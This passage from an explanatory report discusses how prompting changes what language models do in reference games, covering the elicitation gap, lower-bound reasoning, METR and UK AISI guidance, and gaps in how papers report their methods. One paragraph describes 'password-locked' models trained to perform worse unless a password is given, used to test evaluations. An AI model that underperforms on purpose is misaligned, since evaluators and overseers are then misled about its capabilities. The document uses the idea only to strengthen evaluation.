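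These probes raise the same question as the explicit prompt, because Choo and colleagues trained them on 1,600 labelled requests, from which they may have learned part of the classification. To check that the probes weren't just picking up on particular words, the researchers wrote 220 misleading requests. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 percentage points or more, so the models' internal states did contain useful information, though the models may not use it when they reply.

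Direct measurement has not yet revealed a hidden tendency to shorten messages. Hua and Artzi compared the probabilities that IDEFICS and LLaVA gave to shortened messages and to verbatim repetition, but verbatim repetition is very easy to predict. A fairer test would compare two labels of the same length from an earlier description, one that fits only the target and one that fits all four photographs. If the model gave the first label a higher probability, that would show it can tell which words matter, even if it would never send such a short message by default. Outside researchers may be unable to run this test on the strongest models, because companies often restrict access to the probabilities.

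### Why failure under instruction does not prove incapacity

A model can fail under instruction for many reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as misinterpreting the prompt, processing the pictures poorly, lacking a record of earlier rounds or being unable to answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one with only pretraining, that cannot answer a question about a character's false belief in the format the test requires. The model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

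Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a failure counts against a capability only if the model was trying to do the task. IDEFICS and LLaVA never began to shorten their messages, so their results are almost no evidence of how well they would have done if they had tried. The basket speakers under the general principle are a less clear case, because they may have been trying to follow the prompt's other instructions.

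A capability is also easier to establish than to rule out. One suitable set of conditions is enough to establish it, but ruling it out would mean ruling out every set. Nobody can try every prompt, so someone could always claim that the right one would have worked. Firestone describes how comparative psychologists addressed a similar problem with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. His failure to learn it was much better evidence of a missing capability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the most obvious obstacle.

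For language models, the comparable evidence would be a strong model failing to shorten its descriptions even though it recognises the targets, has the full history of the game and has a clear reason to save words.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The four-step argument would be easier to judge if researchers varied one part of the prompt or the game at a time. The table compares a speaker that can judge what its partner needs with one that only follows a procedure.

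| Test | A speaker with its own judgement | A speaker following a procedure | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the instruction to shorten | still shortens over the rounds | stays at the same length | on older models, by adding instructions |
| State a cost per word but give no procedure | starts long and shortens as the partner learns | stays long, or is equally short from the start | on older models |
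| Give a few examples or a little training | needs only a few examples, even from another task | needs many examples of this task | partly |
| Cause confusion about an established label | gives more detail for that target | keeps the label or shortens it further | not as a controlled test |
| Replace the partner midway | gives the newcomer longer descriptions | carries on with the short labels | not with models |

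Zeng and colleagues did not run the first test. Hua and Artzi came closer by adding instructions step by step, but with models that are now obsolete. If a current model shortened its descriptions even without the instruction, the waiting partner or the casual style in the explicit prompt must have been enough for it to work out the rest. If it didn't shorten them, that would support the view that the model was carrying out the procedure, though it could still be capable of more under another prompt.

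A stated penalty for long messages is a stronger test because it gives the speaker a reason to be brief without saying how. It is also the kind of humanlike constraint that Firestone recommends. The speakers in the 2025 word-based game barely reacted to a stated penalty, but a newer model might do better. The change in message length over the rounds would matter more than the average, since a model could be terse from the first message, before its partner has learned anything.

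Harding and Sharadin regard success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The existing training studies were not designed to find the smallest amount of training that works. Hua and colleagues used about 21,000 preference pairs from television scripts, and Vaduguru and colleagues used 10,000 turns of simulated games. It would be better to train copies of one model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. If ten pairs from the scripts produced most of the shortening in the game, it would be hard to believe that the model had learned the skill from them. The control with reversed pairs would be useful here too.

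For the confusion test, researchers could tell the speaker at random that its partner made a mistake, or add a basket that fits an old label. They would have to remove the explicit prompt's line allowing longer labels when the partner keeps making mistakes. Otherwise, the speaker might again write a longer message because it was following instructions. Random feedback would also show whether the humanlike prompt made GPT-5 more responsive to people's successes and mistakes, or whether easy figures explain that result from Jones and colleagues.

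Replacing the partner is probably the most informative test, because the model should then return to long descriptions even though its instructions say to keep shortening them. People returned to long descriptions when Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark brought in a newcomer after six rounds. To do the same, the model would have to recognise that the newcomer has seen none of its record of two-word labels. The newcomer should be a person or a different model, since another copy of the speaker might understand "rect picnic" immediately. In other games, researchers should announce an irrelevant change, such as a new background colour, to check that the model isn't just reacting to the interruption.

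The closest existing evidence on how models treat a new partner comes from Wang and colleagues, who recombined rounds from different pairs. They call this a diagnostic check rather than a causal test, and they ran it only on GPT-5's wordy default behaviour. No speaker had to address a new partner. If a model lengthened its descriptions for a newcomer and then shortened them again, without any instruction about newcomers, it would be doing the part of the task that the explicit prompt had done for it. If it used a short label such as "rect picnic" with the newcomer straight away, its labels would still show that it can choose distinctive words, but not that it knows when a partner will understand them.

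## What evaluation by default behaviour measures and misses

Nobody has yet replaced GPT-5.5's partner midway through a game, so it is unclear how much of the model's brevity depends on its own judgement. Meanwhile, people have to choose models and write prompts using the evidence they have, and the results they should rely on depend on what they want to know.

### Matching the prompt to the question

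A shop considering a model for its help desk should test the model's default behaviour, using the basic prompt the help desk will run on, to find out what customers will read. A developer deciding whether a better prompt is worth the effort and a safety team worried about determined users both need to know what the model can do when someone tries hard. They need strong elicitation, with the best prompts, examples and tools they can find. A researcher who wants to know whether the model infers what a situation requires should use a prompt that gives only a general principle, because a detailed procedure would already tell the model what to do.

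*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar distinction. It advises evaluators to score all models' outputs the same way, but to decide whether to give every model the same prompt based on the purpose of the test. A shared prompt is right for comparing how models respond to that prompt, but it is a poor way to find out what a model can do if the prompt suits that model badly. The guidance adds that elicitation need only aim for the level of ability relevant to the question, not the model's upper limit.

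GPT-5.5 can pass or fail the same test depending on the prompt. A test might require at most 225 words a round, roughly what human pairs used in the fourth round of the January basket study, and at least 90% of baskets in the right place. Under the explicit prompt in June, GPT-5.5 averaged about 173 words and placed 97.5% of baskets correctly in the last round, so it would pass. Under the general-principle prompt, it averaged about 710 words, so it would fail. The experiment therefore supports describing GPT-5.5 as either efficient or needlessly wordy, as long as the description specifies the prompt.

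Neither result answers the shop's question, since both prompts mention brevity. A task-only prompt in the basket game would not fully answer it either, because customers do not ask a help desk to describe twelve baskets. Hua and colleagues' test with official documents is closer to what the shop needs.

### Calculating the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under elicitation and its score by default. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better,

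$$G = S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{default}}.$$

For words, where fewer is better, reversing the order keeps improvements positive. Dividing by the default gives the gap as a proportion:

$$G_W = W_{\text{default}} - W_{\text{elicited}}, \qquad g_W = \frac{G_W}{W_{\text{default}}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues did not run a task-only condition in June, so the general-principle prompt has to stand in for the default here.

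| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per round, general-principle prompt | 1,250.7 | 710.4 |
| Words per round, explicit prompt | 465.3 | 173.3 |
| Gap in words | 785.4 | 537.1 |
| Gap as a proportion | 62.8% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy in round 5, explicit prompt | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Largest possible loss of accuracy in round 5 | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

GPT-5.2 has the larger gap in words, but GPT-5.5 has the larger gap as a proportion. The gap in words matters more to readers. The proportion is better for comparing how strongly the two models responded to the prompt, because GPT-5.2 had more words to cut.

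The gap in accuracy is harder to work out because Zeng and colleagues plot accuracy under the general-principle prompt without stating the figures. They describe it as high, and it cannot exceed 100%, which gives the limits in the last row. The explicit prompt may have lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy in the last round by up to 2.5 percentage points, left it unchanged or even raised it.

Short messages can be useless, so it helps to combine word count with accuracy. With twelve baskets a round, GPT-5.5 used about 15 words per correctly placed basket under the explicit prompt and at least 59 under the general principle. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 42 and at least 104. These figures are approximate because the word counts are averages over five rounds and the accuracy comes from the fifth. Any loss of accuracy under the explicit prompt was therefore far too small to cancel out the saving in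 words.

The full gap from a true default has two parts:

$$W_{\text{default}} - W_{\text{explicit}} = (W_{\text{default}} - W_{\text{principle}}) + (W_{\text{principle}} - W_{\text{explicit}}).$$

The June figures give only the second part. The first could be negative, since parts of the general-principle prompt may have made the models wordier. In that case, GPT-5.2's full gap would be smaller than 785 words.

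### Why an elicited score is only a lower bound

Because nobody can try every prompt, the best score so far shows only that a model can do at least that well. If $T$ is the set of conditions that evaluators tried and $C$ is the set of all conditions that might be relevant, then

$$\max_{c \in T} S(c) \leq \max_{c \in C} S(c).$$

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower but not upper bounds on capabilities.

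More effort makes the bound more informative, but effort is hard to measure. The AI safety lab Apollo Research (2024) wrote that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". The evaluation nonprofit METR (2024) acknowledges that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large improvement within a week. It therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

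A bound can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of an openly released model that becomes much more dangerous as people invent better training methods or better software to run it with.

GPT-5.5's 173 words a round is an upper limit on how many it needs. The explicit prompt was originally developed for GPT-5 and tangrams, so one developed for GPT-5.5 and baskets might reduce the number further.

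### Deciding which failures to fix

Under METR's March 2024 guidelines, evaluators sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should correct these even if they first appear in the final test. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model has trouble using information from earlier in its context. Evaluators should try to overcome it on practice tasks, then count whatever failures remain. A "tradeoff" failure has an easy fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. Evaluators may treat it as either spurious or real, as long as they follow the corresponding procedure.

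METR lists some verbosity mistakes as spurious, but the wordiness in the basket game fits the definition of a tradeoff better, because the instruction to use one or two words that fixed it there would harm most other conversations. The failure would look spurious if a short rule made the model suitably brief in games, customer support and document questions alike. If no rule worked without spelling out the whole procedure, it would look more like a real failure to use the conversation history.

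METR would probably count the misleading sentence and missing pictures in the January basket study as bugs. Its examples of bugs include prompts that give the model incorrect information and tasks where people have helpful information the model lacks. Zeng and colleagues were right to correct both before comparing prompts.

METR also suggests testing the evaluation itself with a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform worse unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, locking the model should not lower its final score. Researchers could do the same in a reference game by training one of the models already trained to form conventions to stay wordy without a password. They would then know that the model had the ability and could see which prompts recovered it.

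METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute's researchers set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of development and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. They also look for obvious failures to fix and try to test every prompting technique that might help. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

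### How elicitation can mislead

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will tend to overestimate the model. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90% with each of 20 prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on 120 independent basket placements. By chance alone, the best of the 20 scores will average about 95%. An evaluator who reports that score without retesting the prompt will overestimate accuracy by about five points on average. A prompt can also overfit the test, for instance by mentioning features that happen to separate one set of baskets.

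The International Network calls failing to keep separate data for tuning and reporting "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 sets of pictures, a researcher might explore with 4, tune the prompt on 71 and keep 25 for the final score. The researcher has to split the data by set of pictures rather than by game, because tuning a prompt on one game gives it some advantage in other games with the same baskets.

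In the reference-game studies, Hua and Artzi tuned their wording on separate pilot games, while Jones and colleagues tuned their humanlike prompt on the same kind of tangram game that they reported. The June basket study was a better test of that prompt because it used new objects and models, although all its sessions drew on the same set of 18 baskets.

Even a valid elicited score may describe behaviour that ordinary users never see. Few people would tell a chatbot that its messages arrive at 500 milliseconds per character and that it should pass for human. A user who wants brevity is more likely to write "keep it short", and nobody has tested GPT-5.5 in the basket game with only that instruction. But a developer could put the explicit prompt into a product, and every user would then benefit without seeing it. It therefore matters who will write the prompt. When the AI Security Institute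 studies misuse, it similarly considers how much skill, knowledge and computing power different kinds of attacker would have.

Comparisons between models and people are misleading if only one side is told to be brief. Under the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 used fewer words than the human pairs in January, but those people were not told to use one or two words. They might also have become much briefer with the same instruction. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5.5 can be brief by human standards, but not that it is better than people at saving words.

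The opposite mistake is to make the comparison too favourable to people. Hua and colleagues compared their models only with speakers who had formed conventions, and Wang and Rambow kept only human games that had gone well. A model could do worse than either group and still match many ordinary participants. People's experience can also act as an unwritten instruction. For example, they may know that researchers who repeat a task probably expect something to change.

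Giving people and models identical instructions would not remove every difference between their situations, because only the people would have to type every word. A fairer design would test both groups with and without the explicit instruction to be brief, then compare how much the instruction changes the length of each group's messages. If people also wrote much shorter messages when told to, a large change would be less peculiar to language models. If people's messages hardly changed because most were already short, that would support the view that the instruction tells models something people work out for themselves.

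### What published papers leave out

Readers can avoid these mistakes only if papers report which model the researchers tested and how. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first posted May 2026, revised September 2026) audited how often papers do so. A search of the OpenAlex database for papers with language-model keywords published between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 met the audit's criteria for testing named models on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and two people coded a sample to check its work. The model also had access to the full text of 4,766 papers.

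Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the most capable model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

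The estimated size of that lag depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers do tend to test models behind the frontier, but the headline figure may exaggerate the gap.

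The results on reporting do not depend on that guess.

| What the paper reports | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Prompting strategy, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Tool use, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting, in the full text | 1.18% |

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. (Using only one of the two human coders would change the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%.) The reference-game papers name their models clearly, but some of their titles are just as broad. The title of the January basket study refers to "LVLMs", or large vision-language models, although its main results come from GPT-5.2. The title of the tangram study by Jones and colleagues refers to "LLMs", although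 GPT-5 was the only LLM that played.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. They found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier, though they had expected this. An old model is therefore a reason to doubt that a result still holds, whether the result was positive or negative.

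The proposed 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, has three core items: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to assess, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences and would be an improvement in most fields, but it wouldn't be enough for communicative efficiency. GPT-5.5's two conditions in the June study could have the same entries for all three items despite a fourfold difference in word count. The checklist's separate item on prompting strategy wouldn't help much either if the entry were only "instructed to be concise", because that describes both prompts.

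### A row for each condition

A better report would give each condition its own table row and publish its full prompt. The table below illustrates this format for GPT-5.5 in the basket game, with the existing results filled in.

| Condition | What it can show | Words per round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | What users get if nobody mentions length | not run | not run |
| "Keep it short" | What an ordinary user can get by asking | not run | not run |
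| General principle | Whether the model infers what to do | 710.4 | high |
| Explicit procedure | Whether it can do it when told how | 173.3 | 97.5% |
| Best prompt tuned on other baskets | What a determined developer could get | not run | not run |
| People, January study | How people behave without the explicit prompt | roughly 450 falling to 225 | over 90% |
| People, explicit procedure | How much the same coaching helps people | not run | not run |

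Four of the seven rows are empty, even though this is one of the best-documented comparisons available. A complete report would also state the date, the reasoning and verbosity settings, the number of sessions, who the listener was, how many prompts the researchers tried before choosing the final one, and the results for every round.

The full prompt is everything the model received. A later version of the June paper lists its parts in order: background on the task, instructions for the role, the required output format, notes on the listener's progress, and the pictures and conversation from each round. Any of these can affect message length. The reminder to "carry forward useful names" was in the text beside the pictures, so a reader who saw only the main instructions would have missed it.

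If researchers publish an entire test, future models may learn it from their training data. The International Network suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private to reduce this risk. In a reference game, researchers could publish all the wording and some example pictures but keep the final test pictures private.

The extra conditions also require more money and time. The June study ran 20 sessions with each model. Running ten sessions for each of the five model rows would take 50, plus the games needed for tuning. Ten human pairs for each of the last two rows would require 40 people, fewer than the 142 who finished the second tangram experiment. Reading the transcripts could take longer than running the games. METR asks evaluators to read every final test run that falls short of the best possible score and explain why it did. That is reasonable for a test of dangerous abilities,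 but a lot to ask of a small study of message length.

A study needs only the rows that bear on its question. A company choosing a model for its help desk could test the task-only prompt and the prompt it plans to use, and skip the human games. A claim that a model cannot communicate efficiently should rest on at least one serious attempt to elicit the behaviour, and a claim that a model does so spontaneously needs the task-only row. For the basket game, the task-only row should come first, because ten sessions per model would supply the missing baseline for the elicitation gap and show whether the general-principle prompt made the models briefer or wordier.
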